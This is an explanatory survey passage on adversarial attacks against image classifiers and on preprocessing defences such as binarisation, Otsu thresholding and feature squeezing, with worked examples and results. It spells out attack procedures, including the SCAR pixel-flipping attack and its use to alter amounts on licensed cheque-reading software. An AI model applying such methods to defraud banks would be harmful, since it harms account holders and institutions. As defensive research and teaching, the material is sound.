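# Binarising inputs against adversarial perturbations, and why preprocessing defences fall to adaptive attacks

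## What adversarial perturbations are and what thresholding does to them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example handwritten digits into 0 to 9 or network traffic into normal and hostile. Most classifiers that researchers attack are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and get the great majority of ordinary inputs right. But an input that a network classifies correctly usually has another close to it that the network gets wrong, and the two can look identical to a person.

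One of the simplest defences is to discard detail before classifying an image. Binarisation does this by rounding every pixel to pure black or pure white. If an attacker adds a faint grey smudge to a scanned digit, binarisation will usually remove it, because the smudged pixels round back to what they were before. The defence works very well on some images and hardly at all on others, and how well it seems to work depends heavily on whether the tester designed the attack to account for the rounding.

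In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the altered inputs adversarial examples and showed how much they differ from ordinary noise. Part of their evidence came from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits used in much of the research on binarisation. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels, with each pixel a shade of grey between 0 and 1. Deliberately chosen changes averaging 0.065 per pixel (root mean square) made one small network misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.3 per pixel, more than four times as large, made it misclassify 4.3% of them. Testing a network on randomly noisy images therefore reveals very little about how well it will withstand changes chosen by an attacker.

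The weakness remains, and theorists are still working out how general it is. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concludes that it affects most convolutional networks, a standard kind of network for images.

### How small is small

Testing a defence requires a precise definition of a "small" change. The attacker adds a change δ to the original input x, a list of pixel values, and submits x + δ. A norm measures the size of δ, and the budget ε is the largest size allowed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the norms in common use. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, max |δᵢ|. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σδᵢ²). The L0 norm is the number of pixels that changed.

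These norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 produces a change of size 0.1 in L∞, 2.8 in L2 and 784 in L0. Turning one pixel from black to white produces a change of size 1 in all three. An L∞ budget of 0.3 therefore allows only the overall shift, while an L0 budget of 10 allows only the single flipped pixel. A claim that a defence is "robust" is incomplete unless it specifies the norm and ε.

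Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) admit in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that budgets of this kind fit real threats poorly. Someone disguising malware, for instance, needs the program to keep working and has no reason to keep the change small. The researchers still defend the budgets, arguing that a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

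### How an attacker finds a perturbation

Training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights and reduce a loss L, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. An attacker with a copy of the network can keep the weights fixed and use gradients to adjust the input's pixels and raise L. The gradient of L with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, contains one number per pixel, which is positive if brightening that pixel raises the loss and negative if darkening it does.

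Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Every pixel moves by the whole of ε, up or down, whichever does more damage.

A classifier with only two pixels is enough to see the arithmetic. Call the pixels a and b, let the score be −3a + 2b, and let a positive score mean class A and anything else class B. The image (0.1, 0.9) scores −0.3 + 1.8 = 1.5, so the classifier answers A, and suppose A is correct. Raising a lowers the score and so does lowering b, so FGSM does both. With ε = 0.35 the result is (0.45, 0.55), which scores −1.35 + 1.10 = −0.25, and the classifier answers B. (A budget of 0.3 would have done, since the score falls by 5ε and zero already counts as B.)

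That is a big change to two pixels, but real images have hundreds or thousands, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the effects add up. If a linear score has n weights of average size m, a perturbation of L∞ size ε can shift it by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. With ε = 0.25, they made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the MNIST test images.

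For a linear score, FGSM finds the worst change there is. A deep network isn't linear, and the direction that looks worst at the starting point may be the wrong one a short way along. The usual answer is projected gradient descent, PGD, which takes many small steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

Here Π is the projection, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started the search from a random point within the budget and, on MNIST, took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3.

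PGD's extra steps can completely change how robust a network appears. FGSM alone was enough to cut the accuracy of one of their ordinary MNIST networks from 99.2% to 6.4%. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a network they trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 90.9% of test images perturbed by FGSM and 0.0% of those perturbed by PGD at the same budget.

### Rounding first, classifying second

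A preprocessing defence applies a transformation T to the input x and passes the result to an ordinary classifier F, called the base classifier, so the whole system computes F(T(x)). Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) write in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* that such defences are attractive because they are simple, need little computation, and can be placed in front of many systems without interfering with training.

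Binarisation is the transformation that compares each pixel with a threshold τ:

T(x)ᵢ = 1 if xᵢ ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

Thresholding is the coarsest form of discretisation, which replaces each value with the nearest of a few allowed values. For k evenly spaced levels, Chen and colleagues use the formula ⌊(k − 1)x + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1), where the half-brackets mean rounding down, and k = 2 gives thresholding at 0.5. Binarising the input is different from binarising the network itself. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) restricted a network's hidden weights and activations (the signals between layers) to ±1 but kept the first layer at full precision.

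Suppose we now put a threshold of 0.5 in front of the two-pixel classifier. The attacked image (0.45, 0.55) rounds to (0, 1), which scores 2, so the classifier outputs A again. The clean image also rounds to (0, 1), so F receives the same input with or without the attack.

How much change can the rounding absorb? Under an L∞ budget of ε the attacker can put a pixel anywhere between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. Suppose the pixel starts more than ε above τ. Then even the lowest value within reach is above τ, and the bit stays 1. Suppose it starts more than ε below. Then the highest value within reach is still below τ, and the bit stays 0. So:

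if |xᵢ − τ| > ε, no change within the budget can alter the bit of pixel i.

When this holds for every pixel, T(x + δ) = T(x) for every allowed δ. It makes no difference how fragile F is or how clever the attacker. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, extend the condition to systems that compare each value with several thresholds. They count the thresholds lying within ε of the input's values, and that count is a ceiling on how many bits can change. A count of zero is a certificate, meaning a proof that no change within the budget can alter the classification of that input. (The proof is that the answer stays the same, which is only worth having if the answer was right to begin with.)

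In the two-pixel image both values lie 0.4 from the threshold, so every L∞ budget below 0.4 is harmless, whereas the plain classifier already failed at 0.3. With a budget of exactly 0.4, the attacker can raise a to 0.5, which rounds up to 1 because it equals the threshold. The input becomes (1, 1), with a score of −1. Rounding now helps the attacker, because it turns a change of 0.4 into a change of 1.

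MNIST is close to the ideal case for this defence. Goodfellow and colleagues describe its images as "essentially binary", since each pixel records roughly ink or no ink, and a histogram by Chen and colleagues shows that most pixels are black or nearly white, with very few in between. At τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, an attacker can flip only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8. Past ε = 0.5, neither thresholding nor any other defence can help because, as Mądry and colleagues observe, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey.

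Mądry and colleagues also came across thresholding by accident. When they trained an MNIST network on PGD examples, its first layer learned to use only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of those did little more than cut off pixel values below some level. They then built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. This suggests that a threshold somewhere in the network is not what makes it robust, or not by itself. It doesn't quite refute binarisation, because the learned filters remove only the differences below the cut-off, while a binariser also removes those above it.

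### Attackers who plan for the rounding

The attack that produced (0.45, 0.55) was a fixed attack, meaning that its designer targeted F without considering T. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence.

The difference shows up even with two pixels. With an L2 budget of 0.42, a fixed attack moves straight towards the line where the plain score is zero and ends at about (0.45, 0.67). The plain classifier gives this image a score of −0.01 and gets it wrong, but the image rounds to (0, 1), which the defended system classifies correctly. A tester who stopped here would report that the defence works. An adaptive attacker keeps b fixed and uses the whole budget to push a over the threshold. The resulting image, (0.52, 0.9), rounds to (1, 1) and scores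 −1, so the defended system gets it wrong. The plain classifier would have given the unrounded image a score of 0.24 and classified it correctly. Rounding has made the original image slightly easier to attack in the L2 norm, because the shortest change that works has length 0.40 with the threshold and about 0.416 without it.

Carlini and colleagues say that resisting an attacker who is unaware of the defence is a bare minimum, and is no evidence of how the defence will fare against later attacks. They apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is that the designer should assume the attacker knows the mechanism. The defender may keep a secret, as cryptographers keep keys, but it must be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. A rounding rule with a threshold at 0.5 is a poor candidate for such a secret.

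An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their access to the system. White-box access lets an attacker inspect the system's internals and compute gradients, while black-box access only lets them submit inputs and observe outputs, either the score for each class or just the winning class. Black-box attackers can still search for a perturbation by trial and error, or run a transfer attack, which means computing a perturbation on a substitute model and trying it on the target. Transfer attacks work because, as Szegedy and colleagues found, a fair share of the adversarial examples made for one network also fool others, including networks trained on different images.

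Binarisation hinders white-box attacks by removing the gradient they rely on. The thresholding function T is flat everywhere except at the threshold, so the gradient through it is zero and FGSM has no direction to follow. This is gradient masking, in which the harmful inputs still exist but the usual attacks can't find them. Attackers bypass it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces T with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.

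### Upper and lower bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly whatever change the attacker makes within the budget. Measuring it directly would mean checking every allowed change to every input, which is infeasible for all but tiny images. Researchers instead attack the system to find an upper bound. If an attack fools the system on 30% of inputs, robust accuracy is at most 70%. It may be far lower, because other attacks might succeed on the remaining inputs.

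Mądry and colleagues tested the same PGD-trained MNIST network against several attacks at ε = 0.3. Its measured accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random restarts. Carlini and Wagner found a much larger gap for defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs. Distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their new attacks succeeded on 100% of images.

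Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. If a proof shows that 60% of a set of inputs keep their correct classification under every allowed change, then robust accuracy on that set is at least 60%. The other 40% may also be safe, because failing to prove that an input is robust doesn't show that an attack on it exists. For example, the thresholding condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a pixel near the threshold may flip without changing the class. Chen and colleagues use this fact when they compute certificates for MNIST.

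For the two-pixel image, the bounds meet because the proof covers every L∞ budget below 0.4 and an attack exists at 0.4. For most real images, there is a gap between the budgets covered by a proof and those at which an attack is known. Within that gap, nobody knows whether the system is robust or the attacks are weak. Certificates are also limited, as Carlini and colleagues point out, because each one covers only a particular input that someone has checked.

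## Scanned digits and bank cheques

Software that reads cheques, forms or number plates usually converts the image to black and white before recognition, since it only has to tell ink from paper. In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) argued that this routine step already protects against adversarial perturbations. They concluded that, for text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". Before a handwritten amount reaches the classifier, a scanner shifts and blurs it slightly and the software binarises it, and they expected few carefully tuned perturbations to survive these changes.

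### Imitating a scanner

The base classifier was LeNet, a small convolutional network that classified 98.96% of the MNIST test digits correctly. Its inputs were three sets of 10,000 images: the ordinary test set, adversarial images from the fast gradient sign method (FGS), and adversarial images from a variant called fast gradient value (FGV). FGV adds ε · ∇ₓL instead of ε · sign(∇ₓL), so it changes a pixel more the more that pixel affects the loss, and the changes are concentrated on fewer pixels.

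To find out what a scanner does to an image, the researchers printed one, scanned it and compared the scan with the original. They then imitated the differences in software by shifting the digit one column to the right, adding random noise, blurring it by about a pixel, and cropping it to 27 by 27 pixels before stretching it back to 28 by 28. They also tried classifying five different crops of each image and adding up the network's predictions, a common way to raise accuracy.

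For binarisation they used Otsu's method, which picks a separate threshold for each image from its histogram, the count of pixels at each shade of grey. Every candidate threshold splits the pixels into a dark group and a light group. Let w₀ and w₁ be the shares of pixels in the two groups and μ₀ and μ₁ their average shades. Otsu's method tries every threshold and keeps the one that maximises

w₀ · w₁ · (μ₀ − μ₁)²

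This quantity is large when both groups are sizeable and their averages are far apart. Maximising it is the same as minimising the spread of shades within the groups.

Suppose an image has ten pixels, with six at 0, three at 1, and one smudge at 0.3. A threshold just below the smudge puts it in the light group, whose average falls to 0.825, and the score is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.825² ≈ 0.163. A threshold above the smudge puts it in the dark group, whose average rises to only 0.043, and the score is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.957² ≈ 0.192. Otsu's method selects the higher threshold because it has the higher score, so the smudge is set to 0 with the other dark pixels.

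The method works best on a histogram with two peaks and a deep valley between them, which is roughly what MNIST has. But because the threshold depends on the image, an attacker who changes many pixels can also move the threshold. The certificate for a fixed threshold therefore doesn't apply unchanged, and Graese and colleagues provide measurements rather than a proof.

This is the share of images that the network got right after each transformation:

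| Transformation | Clean digits | FGS images | FGV images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.96% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Shift by one column | 94.95% | 65.29% | 68.26% |
| Random noise | 98.95% | 28.41% | 57.84% |
| Blur | 98.70% | 58.60% | 64.77% |
| Crop and resize | 98.35% | 78.28% | 76.16% |
| All four together | 97.66% | 79.68% | 71.29% |
| Five crops | 98.67% | 90.94% | 81.66% |
| Binarisation | 98.76% | 99.24% | 99.24% |

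Binarisation outperforms every other defence tested and lowers accuracy on clean digits by only 0.2 percentage points. With binarisation, the network classifies attacked images slightly more accurately than clean ones, probably because the attack set contains only digits that it classified correctly before the attack.

The network's training images were almost purely black and white, so it had seen few grey pixels. Graese and colleagues think this alone "may account for almost all the effectiveness of adversarial examples". That might be true of MNIST, but they didn't binarise any photographs. In their only test on photographs, they applied the imitation scanner to 15,000 FGS images, and a larger network then classified 63% correctly.

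### Images that barely fooled the network

The adversarial images in this test were about as weak as adversarial images can be. In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) generate such images by moving away from the original in growing steps until the network errs, then running a binary search over the last step for the smallest change that still causes the error. The resulting image lies right at the network's decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can make the network classify it correctly again.

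This helps explain much of the table. The random noise changed accuracy on clean digits by only 0.01 percentage points, yet it undid the attack on more than a quarter of the FGS images and more than half of the FGV images. Graese and colleagues also retrained the network on a mixture of clean and transformed digits. The retrained network classified 56.93% of the FGS images correctly without any transformation, because its boundary had moved slightly. An attacker who wanted a perturbation to survive a scanner would push the image well past the boundary, and both results provide little evidence about how well that attack would work.

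This objection is weaker against the binarisation figure. Rozsa and colleagues show one FGV image, a 9 that the network classified as a 4, in which no pixel changes by more than 22 grey levels out of 255, or 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold near 0.5, a change of that size can flip only pixels between about 0.41 and 0.59, and MNIST has few of those. The attacker could triple the perturbation and most pixels would still round to the same value, so binarisation would probably have done well against stronger grey noise too. The experiment does not test an attacker who knows about the threshold and pushes a handful of pixels across it.

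Perturbation size matters more when images are less tidy. In *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019) attacked systems that decide whether a signature is genuine. One of their scenarios was a banking app that accepts photographs of cheques. After computing the attacks, they used Otsu's threshold to clear the background around the ink. This is only half of binarisation, because the ink stayed grey.

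When the attacker wanted the system to reject genuine signatures, Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack succeeded every time before the clearing and about 18 to 22% of the time after it. A cruder one-step gradient attack also succeeded every time before the clearing, but still succeeded 86 to 89% of the time after it. The one-step attack made larger changes, averaging about 4.2 grey levels (root mean square) against 1.4 for the iterative attack, and larger changes are more likely to cross the threshold.

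When Hafemann and colleagues trained the network on adversarial examples, using the method of Mądry and colleagues, the Carlini and Wagner attack needed changes of about 3.3 grey levels to succeed. Thresholding then removed far fewer of these changes, and the attack still worked 76 to 77% of the time. Adding this second defence apparently made thresholding much less effective by forcing the attacker to use perturbations large enough to survive it. None of these attackers knew about the threshold. Hafemann and colleagues say that thresholding is not a robust defence, since someone who knows the threshold can restrict the attack to pixels brighter than it. They add that this restriction makes the search harder for gradient methods, because a pixel then has to jump from zero to above the threshold with nothing in between.

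### Paper and files

There is better evidence that printing and scanning hinder attackers. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) made Tesseract, a widely used open-source program for optical character recognition (OCR), misread printed words as their antonyms. But a perturbation strong enough to work once printed was generally so large that Tesseract rejected the image as too noisy. *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, which deals with classifiers that attribute printed images to a source, likewise reports that printing and scanning degrade a perturbation, so the attacker needs a stronger one.

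Graese and colleagues extend their argument to road signs with a calculation. A car's camera sees a sign many times. If the network classifies each frame correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, they put the chance of 15 wrong frames out of 30 at about one in a million, though their formula gives about one in six million. The independence assumption is doubtful because every frame shows the same altered sign, so a perturbation that fools the network in one frame is likely to fool it in the next.

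In their conclusion, they also write that the defence doesn't apply when the attacker supplies the image directly as a file, for example to change the amount of a deposit into their own account. This exception matters for banks that let customers pay in cheques by phone, because they face roughly the same situation.

### Choosing which pixels to flip

A binariser does not change an image that is already black and white. If x′ contains only zeros and ones, then T(x′) = x′, and the base classifier receives exactly what the attacker sent. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) introduced a black-box attack for this case in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*. It relies on the system's confidence in each answer and has an L0 budget.

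Ordinary attacks don't work well on binarised images, because rounding each pixel to black or white erases a small step in any direction, while a step large enough to flip pixels flips a great many at once. Trying every combination is also impractical, since there are about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 7 pixels out of 784.

The simplest version of their attack, Vanilla-SCAR, is greedy. The attacker flips one pixel, checks the system's confidence in the correct answer, and flips the pixel back. After doing this for every pixel, the attacker keeps the single flip that lowered the confidence most, then repeats the process from the altered image until the system gives a wrong answer or the budget runs out. Seven flips on an MNIST digit take about 5,500 queries, whereas trying every combination of seven pixels would take about 10¹⁶.

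Vanilla-SCAR needs few flips, but it leaves stray dots in open paper where anyone can see them, and it uses a lot of queries. The full attack, SCAR, addresses both problems. To hide the changes, it mostly confines the search to boundary pixels, meaning those with at least one of their eight neighbours in the opposite colour, so the flips look like slightly ragged pen strokes. To save queries, it relies on two regularities. A pixel that mattered in the last round usually still matters, and its neighbours often matter too. Call the drop in confidence from flipping a pixel its gain. Each round then goes as follows:

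1. The attacker measures the gain of every pixel whose last measured gain was at least 0.1, and of the eight neighbours of the pixel flipped last.
2. If the best of these gains is at least 0.1, the attacker flips that pixel and begins the next round without looking further.
3. If not, the attacker measures every boundary pixel and flips the best pixel found, even if its gain is below 0.1.

In the first round, the attacker has nothing to re-measure, so they start by testing the pixels on the boundary. Suppose the system is 95% confident that a digit is a 4, and flipping one pixel at the tip of a stroke lowers this to 80%, a gain of 0.15. If no other boundary pixel gives a larger gain, the attacker flips this one and next tries the pixels around it, which takes only a few queries.

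Restricting the flips to edges may also help the attacker evade speckle removal, a step common in document software. Graese and colleagues conceded that binarisation alone might not stop one existing kind of adversarial noise, but expected speckle removal to take out most of it. An extra pixel on the edge of a stroke is much harder to distinguish from handwriting than an isolated dot.

### Digits, words and amounts

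Balkanski and colleagues set the budget at one fifth of the average number of ink pixels per character. They trained a convolutional network to 99.0% accuracy on binarised MNIST and attacked 100 digits it classified correctly. Vanilla-SCAR fooled it on 80% of them with at most 7 flips out of 784 pixels. SCAR needed slightly more flips but far fewer queries, and both attacks reached nearly 100% within the budget. An existing method that flips randomly chosen pixels whenever doing so helps levelled off at about 40%.

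Graese and colleagues had measured 99.24% accuracy on binarised adversarial digits. The two results differ almost entirely because of the attacks, since the networks are similarly accurate and both receive black-and-white digits. Graese and colleagues tested grey noise designed for a network without a binariser, while the other attack flipped pixels between black and white, which a binariser leaves unchanged.

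Printed text is also vulnerable, even though its letters are more regular than handwriting. Balkanski and colleagues attacked Tesseract with 100 images of four-letter English words, counting an attack as successful only if Tesseract misread the word as another dictionary word. For about half of the words, one flipped pixel was enough. SCAR turned "hail" into "fail" and "race" into "rate", but its success rate was well below 100%, perhaps because many words have no close neighbour in the dictionary. For the word "idle", most single-pixel flips raised Tesseract's confidence in the correct answer, which helps explain why random flipping works so badly.

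Cheques are even harder to attack because the amount appears in both figures and words. A separate classifier reads each, and the system flags the cheque if the two disagree, so the attacker must make both classifiers output the same wrong amount. The attacker first runs SCAR on each part just to lower confidence in the true amount, so that other amounts gain confidence. For each of these candidates, the attacker takes the lower of the two classifiers' confidences, then picks the amount for which this value is highest. Finally, the attacker runs a targeted version of SCAR on both parts to raise confidence in that amount.

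Balkanski and colleagues licensed cheque-reading software from companies that supply major US banks, and their attack succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%). In one case the system read a cheque for $401 as $701, with at least 80% confidence in both the figures and the words. They report that 76.5% of the successes were high-confidence, with at least 50% confidence in each part. (No whole number out of 19 gives that percentage, so one of these numbers must be slightly off.) On the high-confidence cheques, the attack flipped an average of 11.77 pixels in the figures and 14.85 in the words, on images about 1,000 pixels wide. It took 1,615 queries for the figures and 8,757 for the words.

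A success rate of 17% is low for an attack on a classifier, but it is still a concern for a bank because a fraudster with a copy of the software could run the attack in private and submit only the cheques that worked. The main obstacles are getting that copy and making more than 10,000 queries per cheque to a system that reveals its confidence. The attack produces only an image file, and Balkanski and colleagues don't claim that the flips would survive printing and a camera. However, a fraudster can feed a file to a phone in place of the camera's picture, and they say this is easy on Android. Graese and colleagues had excluded this case, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A paper cheque that a bank scans itself may still be fairly safe.

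Work on black-and-white images has remained sparse. Bayram and Barner (2022), in *A Black-Box Attack on Optical Character Recognition Systems*, proposed another attack that searches over combinations of pixels, and noted that most methods still targeted grey or coloured images. Attention has also shifted to newer text readers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attack DeepSeek-OCR, a model that generates text from an image, using only the text it returns. They nudge the image in random directions, score how much the output changes, and estimate a gradient from the scores. In pilot runs, the model repeated itself, broke off early and leaked its prompt. The attack needs no confidence scores, but it probably wouldn't transfer easily to a system that binarises, because a small nudge usually changes nothing there and the estimated gradient would be zero.

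### What binarisation leaves the attacker

No attack is guaranteed to succeed with a few pixel flips against every classifier of binary images. Balkanski and colleagues prove that for images of d pixels and m classes, there is a linear classifier under which every class contains at least one image that withstands d/4 − √(2d log m)/2 flips. For ten classes of MNIST-sized images, that is about 166 flips. The proof picks a random black-and-white pattern for each class, and turning one pattern into another takes many flips. Such a classifier can't read handwriting. The guarantee for typical images is much weaker. A different classifier, which only checks whether more than half the pixels are white, withstands an average of at least √d/8 flips on a random image, which is 3.5 flips at 784 pixels.

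For the networks people use in practice, binarisation changes the kind of perturbation that works. Faint grey noise over the whole image stops working, and the attacker has to find particular pixels and push each one across the threshold. Whether this counts as a stronger defence depends on the norm. An L∞ budget of 0.3 rules out full flips, but seven full flips have an L2 norm of √7, or about 2.65, slightly less than a faint shift of 0.1 across the whole digit. If the attacker can submit a grey image to a binariser with a fixed threshold of 0.5, moving each of the seven pixels just past that threshold is enough. The L2 norm is then about 1.32, and the binariser completes the flips.

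## Feature squeezing with one-bit images

Binarisation doesn't remove a perturbation that flips a few pixels between black and white, but a filter that erases isolated dots can remove some of those flips. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) combined both kinds of filter in *Feature Squeezing*. They reasoned that image formats record far more detail than a classifier needs, and that the extra detail gives an attacker more ways to alter an image. Each filter, which they call a squeezer, maps many similar images to one, which leaves the attacker fewer distinct images to search.

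One squeezer reduces the bit depth from the usual 8 bits per pixel to i bits. This leaves 2ⁱ evenly spaced levels, so the one-bit squeezer is a binariser with its threshold at 0.5.

The other main squeezer is a median filter. It slides a small window, often 2 by 2 pixels, over the image and replaces each pixel with the window's median. A 2 by 2 window has two middle values, and Xu and colleagues take the larger. A lone white pixel on a black background disappears, because every window that contains it also contains three black pixels. For photographs, they added non-local means, which averages each patch with similar patches elsewhere in the image.

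### Classifying the squeezed image

A squeezer can serve as a preprocessing defence, with the network classifying only the squeezed image. Xu and colleagues tested this with fixed attacks on 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used FGSM, Carlini and Wagner's attacks, the basic iterative method (PGD without the random starting point) and JSMA, which makes large changes to the most influential pixels. The table gives the share of attacked MNIST digits that the network classified correctly. In the Carlini and Wagner and JSMA rows, the attacker tried to make the network classify each digit as the next one up.

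| Attack | No squeezer | One bit | Median 2×2 | Median 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (L∞) | 54% | 92% | 61% | 59% |
| Basic iterative method (L∞) | 9% | 87% | 16% | 14% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | 0% | 100% | 70% | 43% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 0% | 83% | 51% | 51% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 0% | 0% | 39% | 67% |
| JSMA (L0) | 27% | 50% | 62% | 82% |
| Clean digits | 99.43% | 99.33% | 99.28% | 98.95% |

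Binarisation works best against the L∞ and L2 attacks. It does nothing against Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which pushes pixels almost all the way from black to white. On CIFAR-10, the 2 by 2 median filter performed best, raising average accuracy across the attacks from 2% to 77%, but it lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 94.8% to 89.3%.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless advise against using a squeezer this way, because an attacker could set every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51. A person would see uniform grey, but the binariser would output whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

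### Comparing the answers

Their actual proposal is a detector. The network classifies the original image and the squeezed image, and the system compares the two answers. Let g(x) be the network's list of class probabilities for image x. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists:

score = ‖g(x) − g(squeeze(x))‖₁

The score runs from 0, when the lists are identical, to 2, when the network is certain of a different class each time. With several squeezers, the system computes a score for each and raises an alarm if the largest exceeds a threshold.

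Suppose there are only three classes, 1, 4 and 7, and an attacker has altered a 1 so that the network classifies it as a 4. The probabilities are (0.03, 0.95, 0.02) for the image as submitted, (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) after binarisation and (0.05, 0.91, 0.04) after smoothing. Binarisation gives a score of 0.87 + 0.89 + 0.02 = 1.78, and smoothing gives 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.08. The larger score, 1.78, is far above the MNIST threshold of 0.0029, so the system rejects the image. A clean 1 might give (0.9995, 0.0003, 0.0002) as submitted, (0.9993, 0.0004, 0.0003) after binarisation and (0.9990, 0.0006, 0.0004) after smoothing. Its scores are 0.0004 and 0.0010, both below the threshold, so it passes.

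Xu and colleagues chose each threshold using clean images alone, so that no more than 5% of them would exceed it. Against the same fixed attacks, the best combinations performed as follows on images held back for testing:

| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | False alarms on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One bit, median | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Five bits, median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
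| ImageNet | Five bits, median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

A false-alarm rate of 4% would hold up 40 of every thousand legitimate cheques. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.40% on MNIST, to compare the feature-squeezing detector with another, reduced the detection rate to 78.75%.

The squeezers complemented each other on MNIST, where binarisation alone caught 56% of the successful Carlini and Wagner L0 attacks aimed at the next digit, and adding the median filter raised this to 91%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, one-bit squeezing changed the network's output on clean images so often that the detection threshold had to rise to 1.9997, almost the maximum, and the detector then caught only 1.3% of attacks.

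Even the better CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14 leaves an attacker a lot of room to avoid detection. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 before squeezing, and 0.05 and 0.95 after it, the predicted class changes, but the score is only 1.0, so the detector doesn't flag the input.

The cruder attacks were harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, the joint detector caught every successful Carlini and Wagner L2 attack but only 21% of FGSM attacks and 55% of basic iterative method attacks. Xu and colleagues suspected this was because the cruder attacks make larger perturbations. That fits FGSM, but the basic iterative method made slightly smaller perturbations than Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack, which the detector caught at least 98% of the time.

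In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) found that a median filter alone cut the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks from nearly 100% to below 6%. They attributed this partly to the attacks' aim of changing the image as little as possible, a weakness also present in the test by Graese and colleagues.

### Attacking the squeezers one at a time

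He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences can add up to a strong one, and took feature squeezing as their main case. Their attacks are adaptive and white-box. Each starts from a search for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · J(F(x′), y)

The first term keeps the change small. J is a penalty that falls as the network F moves towards a wrong answer, y is the correct class (or the attacker's target), and c balances the terms.

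Since rounding leaves no gradient to follow, the researchers optimised against the network without the rounding step. After each step of the search, they rounded a copy of the current image and checked whether the copy fooled the network. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the smallest perturbation that worked. They concede that the method is not guaranteed to succeed, since it relies on finding by chance an image that still fools the network after rounding.

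On MNIST the attack succeeded for every digit at every bit depth except two bits, where it succeeded for 99%. The average L2 size of the perturbation was 3.86 with one bit, 1.69 with two and 1.43 with three, against 1.38 with no squeezer. Only the one-bit squeezer made the attack much harder, and 3.86 probably overstates the perturbation needed to defeat it. Flipping fifteen pixels fully between black and white gives an L2 norm of about 3.87, but Balkanski and colleagues later fooled a different MNIST network on 80% of digits with seven flips or fewer.

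The median filter was easier to attack because a gradient can pass through it to whichever pixel supplied the median, so He and colleagues treated the filter as part of the network. With a 3 by 3 window, they fooled the network on every digit with perturbations averaging 1.29 in L2 norm, slightly smaller than they needed with no filter. With a 5 by 5 window, the average fell to 0.61, presumably because a filter that wide already damages the pen strokes.

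### Attacking them together

To beat the joint detector, an attacker needs an image that the network gets wrong in much the same way before and after squeezing. He and colleagues ran two copies of the network, one on the image and one on its smoothed version, and followed the gradients of both equally. They left the binarised version out of the gradient but included it when they checked the score. (Xu and colleagues, who later ran the attack's code, describe the objective as also containing a penalty on the score.)

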